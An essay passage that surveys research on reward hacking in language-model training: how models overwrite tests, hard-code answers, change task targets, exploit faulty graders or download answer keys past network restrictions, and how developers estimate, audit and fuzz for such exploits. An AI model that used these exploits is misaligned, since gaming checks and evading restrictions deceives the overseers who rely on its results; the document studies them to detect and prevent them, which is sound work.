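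One problem was to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. The smaller model tried several sums, decided the problem might contain an error, and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 and changed the target to 175. The larger model reasoned that it could make the test accept anything, then did so and left the answer blank.

Both loopholes were open to both models, but after training each model relied on only one. Making the test file read-only would stop the larger model's exploit but not the smaller model's. Restoring the original numbers and target before grading would do the reverse.

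Khalifa and colleagues attribute the larger model's choice to the examples, in which o4-mini had cheated by changing the test. This is plausible, although the two models also differ in size. The larger model's hacking rate also depended more on how the researchers sampled its answers. It was 96 percent when the model always chose the most likely next token and 85 percent with ordinary random sampling, while the smaller model's rate stayed at about 60 percent.

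The habit carried over to other tasks in a different form. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the researchers showed the models a few of the tests and used another language model to look for cheating in the solutions that passed them. It flagged 4 percent of these solutions from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Countdown, and 41 percent afterward. For Qwen3-8B, it flagged 3 percent after fine-tuning and 17 percent after reinforcement learning.

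The typical exploit on HumanEval was to hard-code the answers to the visible tests, which the Countdown task had never rewarded. The exact rates are uncertain because the monitoring model's agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial. But the increases are large enough to suggest that training in one faulty environment can make a model more likely to use a different exploit in another.

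### Being able to cheat and tending to cheat

A model is capable of an exploit if it can carry it out when something prompts it to try. Exposure depends on the model's propensity to use the exploit under the ordinary training prompt, and capability only limits how high that exposure can be.

EleutherAI's djinn, a testbed of programming problems, shows how much capability and propensity can differ. Each of its 26 exploit types has its own faulty grader. Some exploits are trivial, such as inserting a particular string as a comment. In a harder one, the submitted program alters its own test inputs so that the grader compares its output with the answers to easier cases. Each problem contains a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which the model could in principle work out the exploit. A secure grader checks the same submissions, and the gap between the faulty and secure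 graders' scores measures hacking.

EleutherAI mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The slow learning mentioned earlier persisted with single attempts, second attempts with feedback, and different exploit mixtures and training settings. In one run, the gap between the graders grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the faulty grader missed, not from hacking in the intended sense.

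EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for exploits, both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, succeeded on about 35 percent of the problems. When it didn't, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited the grader about 25 percent of the time, while Qwen 3 32B did so less than 5 percent of the time.

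GPT-OSS and Qwen were about equally capable of finding new exploits, but GPT-OSS was at least five times as likely to use them unasked. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. There were a few exceptions. For example, neither model managed to write a program that replaces a component it was supposed to use until after fine-tuning. EleutherAI speculates that Qwen's low tendency to use exploits unasked also explains why it learned slowly under reinforcement learning. Testing this would require training GPT-OSS in the same way.

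A single model can show the same contrast. Khalifa and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with a prompt that described how to override the test, and both models did so in nearly every rollout. When the researchers removed the description from the prompt after training, the hacking almost disappeared, although the models could certainly still rewrite a short function.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* separates understanding an exploit from using it. After training, the researchers showed each model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether the code solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and what mechanism would explain the difference. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered all three questions well for 82 percent of the hacks, compared with 65 percent for the base version of Llama 3. That was the highest score in the comparison, but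 the model's own hacking rate was 48 percent, lower than the other instruction-tuned models' and about the same as the base models'. The paper suggests that the model's safety training partly suppressed the behaviour. But explaining a hack is easier than inventing one, so the score may overstate the model's ability to find hacks on its own.

### Reading about cheating

The hacks in *Countdown-Code* were examples a model could copy. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude models to test whether text that only discusses reward hacking can also change how likely a model is to hack.

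The researchers had a language model write two large collections of documents, one in which Claude always hacks its reward when it gets the chance and one in which it never does and always follows the user's intent. Neither collection includes an example of a hack. Both use words about reward hacking and machine learning at similar rates, so vocabulary alone is unlikely to have caused the difference in the results.

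The largest model originally hacked on 4.7 percent of a set of everyday tasks. The rate rose to 9.1 percent after training on the first collection and fell to 3.5 percent after training on the second. For a version of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, the rate started at 4.1 percent and became 7.2 percent after the first collection or 2.9 percent after the second. The pattern did not hold for every model, since one did not hack more after the first collection and another did not hack less after the second. Some of the criteria were also loose enough that an overly pretentious description of a painting could count as a hack.

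A stricter test used programming problems in which the model could see the grading code, including comments that pointed out a flaw. After a short round of training on answer format, Haiku tried to overwrite the grading code in 0.02 percent of cases. The version trained on the pro-hacking documents tried in 0.09 percent of cases. It was the only version to succeed, which it did in 0.03 percent of all attempts at the problems.

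That is a large relative increase in a very rare behaviour. At 256 rollouts per step, a success rate of 0.03 percent gives an exposure of about 0.08, far below the level at which exploits began to spread quickly in the runs of Lyu and colleagues. More realistic training afterwards reduced the overwriting to zero or nearly zero. It also weakened the effects on milder behaviour but did not always remove them.

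The documents may still matter if a model later enters a faulty environment. Hu and colleagues gave models ordinary helpfulness training, and afterwards all of them rarely reasoned about reward. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted hacks. All the models hacked more, but those that had read the pro-hacking documents reasoned about maximising reward much more often. This shows a lasting difference in how the models reasoned, but is weaker evidence that they differed in how often they cheated.

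EleutherAI has since trained a Qwen 3 model on documents about reward hacking to make it hack in djinn, where ordinary training had largely failed. The model was built in August 2026 and released as *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*. Nearly 3,000 of its roughly 73,000 training documents on reward hacking were about djinn's own exploits. When given a prompt that asked for hacks and described the faulty grader, it hacked the grader in 2.1 percent of attempts, compared with 0.9 percent for the original Qwen3-8B.

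After the model read documents about exploits, most of its exploits belonged to the three types it had already used most. The documents described other types too, but these did not become common. Reading them therefore seems to have strengthened the model's existing tendencies more than it added new ones. It also lowered the honest success rate from 15.3 to 7.9 percent.

Under GRPO, the new model was hacking almost constantly within tens of steps when many training problems allowed its three favoured exploits. When few problems allowed them, hacking didn't rise sharply. Both the exploits the model tends to try and the mix of problems affect how often a rollout contains an exploit that its grader will accept.

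### What an audit by request can miss

A natural way to check an environment is to ask a strong model to break it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which three leading models tried to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the graders' code. They found exploits in 409 of the tasks (22 percent). In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found exploits in 47 of the 89 tasks.

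Asking models for exploits establishes that the loopholes exist and that some current models can use them, but a developer can't learn from this which loopholes a particular policy will use in training. If auditors of djinn had only asked for exploits, they would have rated the fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B about equally dangerous, even though the two models behaved very differently when they weren't asked.

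A low score can also mislead, because training needs only a small number of successes to reinforce. When asked to hack, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* succeeded in only about one attempt in 50, but with the right mix of problems, that rate was enough for training to reinforce hacking.

Asking for exploits can also point a model towards the wrong ones. In a separate study of how to estimate the probability of rare exploits, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on hacks and examined its reasoning as it began to exploit types of grader it hadn't trained on. Early in training, the reasoning behind 62.5 percent of its 56 successful exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". Later, when the model hacked often, this was true of only 17 percent of 192 exploits. The early exploits looked accidental, as if the model had tried to solve the problem and written code that happened to fool the grader.

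The small Qwen model that changed the Countdown target also reasoned that the task was faulty and adjusted it. A model told to search for loopholes might go straight to the test file and never produce this exploit. Reinforcement learning rewards an accidental exploit as much as a deliberate one, so an audit also needs samples from the policy under the prompt that training will use. The developer should collect these samples after any fine-tuning, because a small share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data can change the result.

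Asking a policy for exploits is still useful for finding ones it could use but seldom does. Its propensity to use them can rise quickly after a change of prompt or a new batch of fine-tuning data, as it did in *Countdown-Code*, and the developer may not think to repeat the audit. Exploits that appear without a request need fixing before the run starts, and those that appear only on request need continued monitoring.

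No audit before training can cover everything the policy will do later. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run for a model that works in teams of agents, using 147 environments that the developers had audited. They still made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories for the environments during the run. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, but many closed exploits that the developers had found by examining the model's rollouts every one to three days.

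When developers closed one route, the model often found another. In one set of programming tasks, the agents could find the correct solution in the project's saved history. After the developers removed it, agents in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the project or the correct change from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In response, the developers restricted which sites the agents could reach once a task had begun.

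## Estimating the probability of an exploit nobody has seen

Developers can close an exploit once they see it in a policy's rollouts. Before then, they need to estimate how likely the policy is to produce it.

### What a clean sample can establish

The simplest method is to sample rollouts from the policy under the training prompt and count the exploits. Suppose n rollouts contain none. The rate may still be above zero, but high rates are now implausible. At a true rate of p, the chance of missing every time is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, as before, which is close to e<sup>−np</sup> when p is small. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

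e<sup>−np</sup> = 0.05, so p = (ln 20) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 rollouts with no exploit, a developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the policy's exploit rate is below about 0.3 percent per rollout. For n rollouts, this upper bound is about 3/n, or 4.6/n at 99 percent confidence. If one of the n rollouts contains an exploit, the 95 percent bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The bound applies to the exploit rate averaged over the sampled prompts, so a rate below 0.3 percent is compatible with an exploit that the policy uses every time on 0.2 percent of the prompts. The bound also applies only to the policy that produced the samples, so it does not limit the exploit rate after a few hundred more training steps.

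Small samples can hide large differences between models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most likely next token, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests and Phi-4 to 1.0 percent. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them and Phi-4 to 27 percent.

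Some of that increase could come from the judge that labelled the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm across 10,000 harmless answers. Likewise, a developer counting exploits cannot measure a rate far below the detector's false alarm rate without checking the flagged cases by hand.

Compute is the other limit. Estimating a rate p to within about 10 percent takes roughly 100/p rollouts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 10<sup>11</sup> for an event with a probability of one in a billion.

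### Sampling from a model that cheats more often

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing rollouts from a different model, called the proposal, which produces the exploit more often. Each exploit then counts for less, in proportion to how much more likely the proposal was to write it:

estimated rate = (1/n) × the sum, over rollouts with an exploit, of P(rollout) ÷ Q(rollout)

A rollout's weight is P ÷ Q, where P is its probability under the policy and Q is its probability under the proposal. A developer can calculate P and Q exactly by multiplying the probabilities that each model gives to the rollout's successive tokens.

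In the Python example, the policy writes an early exit in 1 of 100,000 rollouts. Suppose a proposal writes the same code in 1 of 5. Each exploit then has a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.00005. A sample of 1,000 rollouts from the proposal contains about 200 exploits, so the estimate is 200 × 0.00005 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the policy's actual rate. A sample of 1,000 rollouts from the policy itself would almost certainly contain no exploits.

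The method works badly if the proposal rarely reaches the exploit in the way the policy usually does. Suppose the policy exits early on purpose in 1 in a million rollouts. In another 9 in a million, it ends an honest attempt with the exit command out of habit, as it would in a stand-alone script, and the program stops before the tests run. A proposal model trained on deliberate cheats exits on purpose in 1 in 5 rollouts, but out of habit in only 1 in a million.

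A sample of 1,000 rollouts from this proposal will again contain about 200 exploits, and nearly always all of them will be deliberate. Each has a weight of 0.000005, so the estimate is 1 in a million, which is ten times too low. About one such sample in 1,000 will include a single habitual exit, whose weight of 9 raises the estimate to about 900 times the true rate. Over many samples, the estimates average to the true rate, but a developer who takes one sample will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low.

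Yang and colleagues give a formula for the size of the error. If r is the proportion of the proposal's rollouts that contain the exploit, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, is

(1 − r + χ²) ÷ (n × r)

The χ² term is the chi-squared divergence between the policy's mix of routes to the exploit and the proposal's mix. If the proposal had made both kinds of early exit more common by the same factor, χ² would be zero and the typical error would be about 6 percent. In the bad case, χ² is about 162,000 and the standard deviation is 28 times the true rate.

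The developer could not detect the problem from the sample. All 200 exploits have the same weight, which normally indicates a reliable estimate. But as Yang and colleagues point out, the observed weights cannot show whether the proposal covers routes missing from the sample.

### Borrowing the reasoning of a model that cheats

In the GPT-OSS 20B study from the previous section, EleutherAI tried importance sampling on reward exploits with a technique it calls reasoning interpolation. The researchers saved checkpoints while training the model on 14 types of djinn exploit, to estimate how often each checkpoint would use other types.

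They first made a donor model by fine-tuning another copy of GPT-OSS on exploits of those other types. Each training example went straight from the problem to the exploit, with no reasoning. When the researchers let the donor reason before answering, it still produced exploits about 34 percent of the time, and its reasoning usually mentioned the plan to cheat. They took the first few words of this reasoning, had the model under study continue from them, and weighted each resulting exploit by how likely the two models were to write those opening words.

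The borrowed words are meant to be natural for the model under study. The donor's fine-tuning never included reasoning, so its way of reasoning should have changed little. At the first checkpoint, five borrowed words led to an exploit 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Openings from a fine-tuned Qwen model led to an exploit 3.8 percent of the time, but GPT-OSS was far less likely to write such words itself.

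To check the estimates, EleutherAI also measured the exploit rates by plain sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 4.5 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

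The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate at that checkpoint is uncertain because it comes from two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but even the lowest rate reasonably compatible with two exploits is thousands of times higher than the estimate. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. The early estimates depended on one to ten successful exploits with very unequal weights. The last two estimates are the right order of magnitude, but they are above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

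The estimates came close to the true rates only after the exploits had become common enough to find by plain sampling. EleutherAI concludes that the method cannot certify that a training run is unlikely to produce reward hacking.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. For each exploit type, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the type would ever appear in more than 10 percent of attempts. All six cases that passed 10 percent had steeper slopes than all ten that did not. With openings from the Qwen donor, when one case that passed 10 percent was paired at random with one that did not, the slope ranked them correctly 82 percent of the time. With Claude's openings, it did so only 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

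EleutherAI itself gives reasons to discount the perfect score. Of the ten negative cases, eight came from control models that had never trained on exploits and only two from the exploit-trained model, so the test mostly involved telling a model trained to cheat from models trained on something else. A developer watching a real run would need to distinguish exploits that emerge from exploits that don't under the same training. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, partly because its learning curve was more predictable.

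The method is also limited as an early warning because the donor had trained on examples of the exploits it helped to predict. A developer would already need to know about an exploit to build a donor for it.

### Cheating without a plan to cheat

The estimates were too low because the donor's reasoning differed from the reasoning that usually preceded exploits. EleutherAI had assumed that a reasoning model would most likely reach a rare exploit by first thinking about how to cheat, and the donor often brought up the exploit within its first four words. But most of the early exploits followed reasoning with no words such as "exploit" or "bypass", as the previous section described. Even at checkpoint 44, when most of the reasoning did contain such a word, the first one typically appeared about 40 percent of the way through.

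One of the two exploits found at the first checkpoint shows how a model might cheat by accident. The faulty grader skipped all its tests if the submitted code contained a particular string, and the prompt contained a hint about this. A model that copied the string into a comment while tidying its code would pass without planning to cheat. EleutherAI does not say that this happened, and a search for a few words could miss reasoning that describes a cheat in other terms.

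A monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of intent to cheat could miss the first rewarded exploits, which start the growth. An estimate based on deliberate cheating would miss them too.

### Better proposals

Angell and colleagues had more success with importance sampling, at rates as low as those EleutherAI struggled with. They built their proposals by adding a vector to the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse. To keep the altered model close to the original, they also mixed in the original's token probabilities or switched back to the original partway through an answer. Five hundred samples were enough for harmful answers with a probability of around one in 10,000, and the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

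Rarity therefore can't explain EleutherAI's failure. A more likely explanation is that a model's refusals depend largely on one tendency, so weakening that tendency produces harmful answers similar to those the original model occasionally gives. By contrast, no single tendency connects a deliberate early exit with a habitual one.

Yang and colleagues train the proposal instead. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, adjusts a copy of the model to raise a score associated with the event, with a penalty to keep the copy from drifting too far from the original. The score should be high on every important route to the event, but it doesn't have to define the event exactly. For early exit, a suitable score might be the probability of writing the exit command for any reason, since both the deliberate and the habitual routes include that command.

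The researchers tested the method mainly on whether a given token would appear in a short text, because they could calculate that probability independently. For events with probabilities between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−7</sup>, 95 percent of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value, using only 128 samples once the proposal was trained. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method used at least 800 times less computation on average than plain sampling, including the computation for training.

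This is impressive, but the models were small, the texts were at most 50 tokens long, and a suitable score was available for every event. Reward exploits can take thousands of tokens, and the weights become less stable as small differences between the models multiply. Plain sampling is also more efficient for more common events. In a test where three words had to appear in order, the method was more efficient only for events rarer than about 1 in 10,000. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, the lowest exposure at which an exploit took off was 0.75 percent of rollouts, which a few hundred plain samples can detect. Rare-event methods are more relevant to long runs, where an exploit has time to grow from a much lower starting rate.

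*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the last. At each stage, the method concentrates on samples that are closer to the event, so it needs a way to score closeness. A program that passes four of five tests might count as close to passing all five, but there is no obvious way to score how close a program came to exiting early.

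Researchers also disagree about which errors are acceptable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimators on very small models, for probabilities between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>. Earlier methods that searched for texts that trigger the event often found none and returned an estimate of zero. The paper's own method usually did best when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could beat it when underestimates counted much more.

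For a developer deciding whether to start a run, underestimating an exploit's probability is usually worse than overestimating it, because it can leave a loophole open for the whole run rather than lead to an unnecessary repair. Importance sampling with a poor proposal distribution tends to underestimate the probability.

### Testing what the policy understands

Another approach is to look for changes in the policy that come before the exploit becomes common. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* asks each checkpoint of a model in training whether a hack solves the task, whether the faulty grader would accept it, and why. Two other language models grade the answers, and the warning score is the share of hacks for which all three answers are good.

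In a run with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, the model's judgements of correctness passed the study's threshold at about step 27, its predictions of the grader's verdict at step 47, and its explanations of the exploit at step 103. Hacking reached a sustained 25 percent of rollouts at about step 164.

The score also distinguished between checkpoints with similarly low hacking rates. Among checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5 percent of rollouts, those with the lowest scores were still hacking in about 5 percent 20 steps later, while those with the highest scores had reached 37 percent.

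A low hacking rate can also be misleading after a faulty reward is fixed. At about step 180, the researchers replaced the faulty reward with the true one. Hacking fell from 40 to 3 percent, but the warning score stayed above 70 percent. When they brought back the faulty reward 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25 percent within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

The score predicts frequent hacking, but not necessarily the first hack. In one example from the paper, the model submitted an object that compares as equal to anything at step 40, long before it could reliably explain exploits. Its reasoning at that step described the trick as a valid solution. By step 140, its reasoning described the code as failing to solve the problem but likely to pass the tests. This fits EleutherAI's finding that accidental exploits come before deliberate ones. It also suggests that understanding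 exploits may result partly from earlier rewarded hacks, as well as lead to later ones.

The researchers chose the warning level after seeing the results, and they tested the model on kinds of hack they already knew. A policy could score poorly on these questions and still learn an exploit they didn't cover.

### Searching the grader instead

Developers can also look for loopholes without sampling the policy. Fuzzing, a software-testing technique, feeds a program many unusual inputs to find ones it handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to graders. The method generates wrong answers of predefined types, such as a program that only prints the expected output or a solution with two contradictory results, and runs each one through both the grader and a stricter reference version. An answer that the grader accepts but the stricter version rejects points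 to a possible loophole.

Ray tried this on deliberately flawed graders, which accepted 83 percent of the wrong mathematics answers, 87 percent of the wrong tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 56 percent of the wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none. Ray also added the checks one at a time to see which mattered most. For programs, no longer accepting printed text as proof of success cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 55 to 26 percent, and hidden tests cut it to zero.

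The method also found a weakness in math-verify, an existing open-source grader. The grader accepted all ten answers that contained the correct number but didn't clearly mark it as the final answer. This may not be a flaw if the task doesn't require a marked answer.

Fuzzing measures the false-positive rate component of exposure, but not the policy's propensity. Ray notes that the generated answers don't represent what a trained model would write. A random search through the mathematics answers found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, but only because the collection was full of exploits. A fuzzer that tried overlong outputs might well find the memory bug in the Python example, even though the policy can't reach it. A fixed list of mutations could also miss the habitual early exit, which is within the policy's reach. The zero rates for the strict graders apply only to the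 answers Ray generated.

A trained adversary searches more flexibly. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other. The Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model, a neural network that predicts human preferences. The Auditor learns to use the reward model's internal activations to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers. The Hacker also gets more reward when the Auditor fails to detect it, so it keeps looking for new exploits. In a later stage, the Auditor reduces the reward for suspicious answers while an ordinary policy trains.

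This search depends partly on the policy, because the Hacker starts from the same fine-tuned model and incurs a penalty for moving away from it. Any exploit the Hacker learns is therefore one that reinforcement learning can reach from that model, which fuzzing can't establish. But the Hacker's extra reward for avoiding detection may lead it to different exploits than ordinary training would find. If the Hacker finds nothing, a longer search or another random start might still find an exploit.

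The Auditor worked well on the kinds of exploit it had trained on. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced cheating on programming tasks from 57 percent under ordinary training to 18 percent. It was much less reliable on other kinds of exploit. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) or padded answers, it ranked a good programming answer above a cheat only 55 to 58 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent.

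### Kinds of exploit nobody has listed

A developer who counts exploits by matching known patterns will record an unfamiliar exploit as an honest success, so even a million clean rollouts put no bound on its rate. The developer can instead count as a hit any rollout that earns the proxy reward but fails a stricter check, such as hidden tests or an expert's review. The 3/n rule then bounds the combined rate of every exploit that the stricter check catches, including kinds nobody has seen. Honest programs with undetected bugs will also count as hits, so someone has to read the hits to separate them from exploits. An exploit that passes both checks will still go unnoticed.

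Keeping the samples also helps, because a developer who discovers a new kind of exploit can search the old rollouts for it. This works with samples drawn directly from the policy but can fail with importance sampling, because a proposal distribution that concentrates on one kind of exploit may almost never produce another.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that avoids this problem by sampling only from the original model. The method starts many answers at once, gives them equal weights that add up to one, and pauses at intervals to compare them. It copies the partial answers that look promising, splitting their weight among the copies, and drops some of the others, passing their weight to similar answers. If one answer with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies with weights of 0.001, and two of these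 end in the event, they add 0.002 to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average regardless of how the method chooses promising answers, but poor choices make it very noisy. When the researchers grouped the answers at random, 91 percent of their estimates were zero.

They tested changing the definition of the event after sampling. They first estimated how often a small model wrote a highly toxic story, then lowered the toxicity threshold to include milder stories and reused the same samples. The true rate under the lower threshold was 2.9 in 10,000. Their method's estimates were mostly within 2 percent of this, while the method of Angell and colleagues gave 1.2 in 10,000.

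The milder stories were similar to the original event, so a search for toxic stories would naturally come across them. An unfamiliar exploit may have nothing in common with the one the developer was looking for. The estimate would still be correct on average, but the samples might contain no examples of the unfamiliar exploit.

If a stricter check has caught several kinds of exploit, we can use the sample to estimate the chance that the next rollout shows a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate, one of the ecologists' methods mentioned earlier, divides the number of kinds that appeared exactly once by the number of rollouts sampled. If 10,000 rollouts contain nine kinds of exploit, three of which appeared only once, the chance is about 3 in 10,000. This estimate holds only for that policy and that way of grouping exploits.

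## How the reachable exploits change as policies grow stronger

A sample of rollouts shows which exploits a policy uses when the sample is taken. Training then changes the policy, and a developer may later put a stronger model into the same environment. The stronger model may reach new exploits, but it can also lose some that the weaker one reached.

Suppose the invented model that repairs Python functions, which hard-codes answers in 1 of 50 rollouts, does so mostly when it can't find the function's bug. A successor that can repair nearly every function might hard-code in only 1 of 5,000 rollouts, or about 15 times in a short run of 76,800 rollouts. If the successor is also good at low-level software attacks, it might use the memory bug in 1 of 2,000 rollouts, or about 38 times. The grader has the same loopholes as before, but a developer who fixed only what the first model exploited would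 have left the memory bug unfixed.

### Changes that widen reach

New skills matter most for exploits that take several steps, like the ten-step exploit described earlier, which had a one-in-a-million chance of success. Suppose the policy learned from honest tasks to get each step right 90 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. It would still have to try the exploit, but it would complete all ten steps in 35 percent of attempts, even if it had never been rewarded for the exploit before.

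Anthropic's 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes two exploits that the company had not seen before in the evaluations where they occurred. One evaluation timed a program that trains a language model. Mythos Preview moved the real computation into a function that ran outside the timed part, which left only a lookup to be timed. The other evaluation asked for a time-series forecast, and Mythos Preview found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Both loopholes were presumably open to the earlier models that took the same tests. Training on test data is an old trick in machine learning, but it was new for a model to find the data and use them in this evaluation.

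The card also describes Anthropic's review of several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. In about 0.05 percent of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it skip the work, and in about 0.01 percent it succeeded. In a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, with 512 rollouts per step, that success rate would give one success about every 20 steps and more than 500 by the end. These exploits take more technical skill than hard-coding, but a current model already succeeds often enough for a long run to reinforce them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another 2026 evaluation in which models used a previously unknown software flaw, which a reviewer could not have included in a list of loopholes to fix.

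A policy can also reach more exploits because it knows more about how graders work. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The growth laws discussed earlier assume that a policy first finds an exploit by chance. A reward-seeking policy depends less on chance because it can look for the weak point of a grader it has never encountered. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a test of reward-seeking by OpenAI and Apollo Research. When human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences, OpenAI's o3 favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

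Hints can also give a policy the knowledge it needs to exploit a reward. thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes a 2025 study in which Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to hack. The model then learned to hack when it was trained in some of Anthropic's real coding environments.

Agents can also learn exploits from other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents built on six frontier models could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as having failed review. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they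 had seen only an empty record.

Vaid's agents were not in training, but the result matters for developers who train models in teams, because teammates' rollouts are not independent. Suppose eight agents work in two rounds, and each would use a certain exploit in 1 of 1,000 attempts when working alone. About 0.7 percent of agents will have a teammate who used the exploit in the first round. If 94 percent of those agents copy it, the exploit's frequency rises from 0.1 percent in the first round to about 0.75 percent in the second, before training has updated the policy.

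Longer episodes give a policy more opportunities to start an exploit. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting one, an episode of 10 actions has a 0.1 percent chance of containing an exploit, and an episode of 1,000 actions has a 9.5 percent chance. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* links tasks into chains to imitate long episodes. The chance per action probably rises as honest attempts fail. Anthropic advises outside testers to check that every challenge is solvable, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do it. More rollouts also put more exploits within reach, even if the policy stays the same, as with the early exit in the Python example.

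### Can training create an exploit the model never sampled?

Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything new or only makes it more likely to produce what it already could. The debate is about correct solutions, but it applies equally to exploits.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. For a single problem, pass@k has the same formula as the chance that at least one of k samples hits an exploit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding that training often improved pass@1 but failed to raise pass@k at large k, and sometimes lowered it.

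An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model solves every problem in a set 2 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 2 percent, and its pass@256 is over 99 percent. After training, it solves 70 percent of the problems nine times out of ten, but solves each of the rest only once in 10,000 attempts. Its pass@1 has risen to 63 percent, while its pass@256 has fallen to 71 percent. The trained model is far more useful, but it will almost always fail the remaining 30 percent of problems, even with 256 attempts at each.

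According to the curriculum paper, the limit arises because the model never samples a correct answer to the problems that most need a new kind of reasoning, so those problems provide no reward to learn from. Meanwhile, training concentrates the policy on its usual solutions, and some rare ones disappear.

Critics of this view reply that a model can get past the limit in stages. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves a model on small sub-tasks it can already solve, which it then combines into chains of reasoning that the original model never produced. The curriculum paper agrees that standard training gets stuck but argues that a well-chosen sequence of problems moves the limit.

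The dispute is still open in 2026, though it has narrowed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues for new skills but acknowledges a growing body of research against that view. Both sides agree that training can't reward a solution the policy never samples. They disagree about whether rewarding easier successes can make that solution common enough to sample. Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so a solution counts as "new" if it didn't appear in k samples from the original model, and a larger k might have turned it up.

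If training only reweights what the starting policy can already do, a sufficiently large sample from that policy will contain nearly every exploit that training could strengthen. If training also combines skills, a sample without exploits is less reassuring. A policy might learn to read configuration files on one honest task and to write network requests on another, and later combine them to fetch an answer key. I think developers should assume that this can happen in a long run on varied tasks. It is somewhat reassuring that rare exploits should disappear if they earn no reward, just as rare solutions do and as the planted patterns did in the mathematics runs of Lyu and colleagues.

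### Sudden shifts in early experiments

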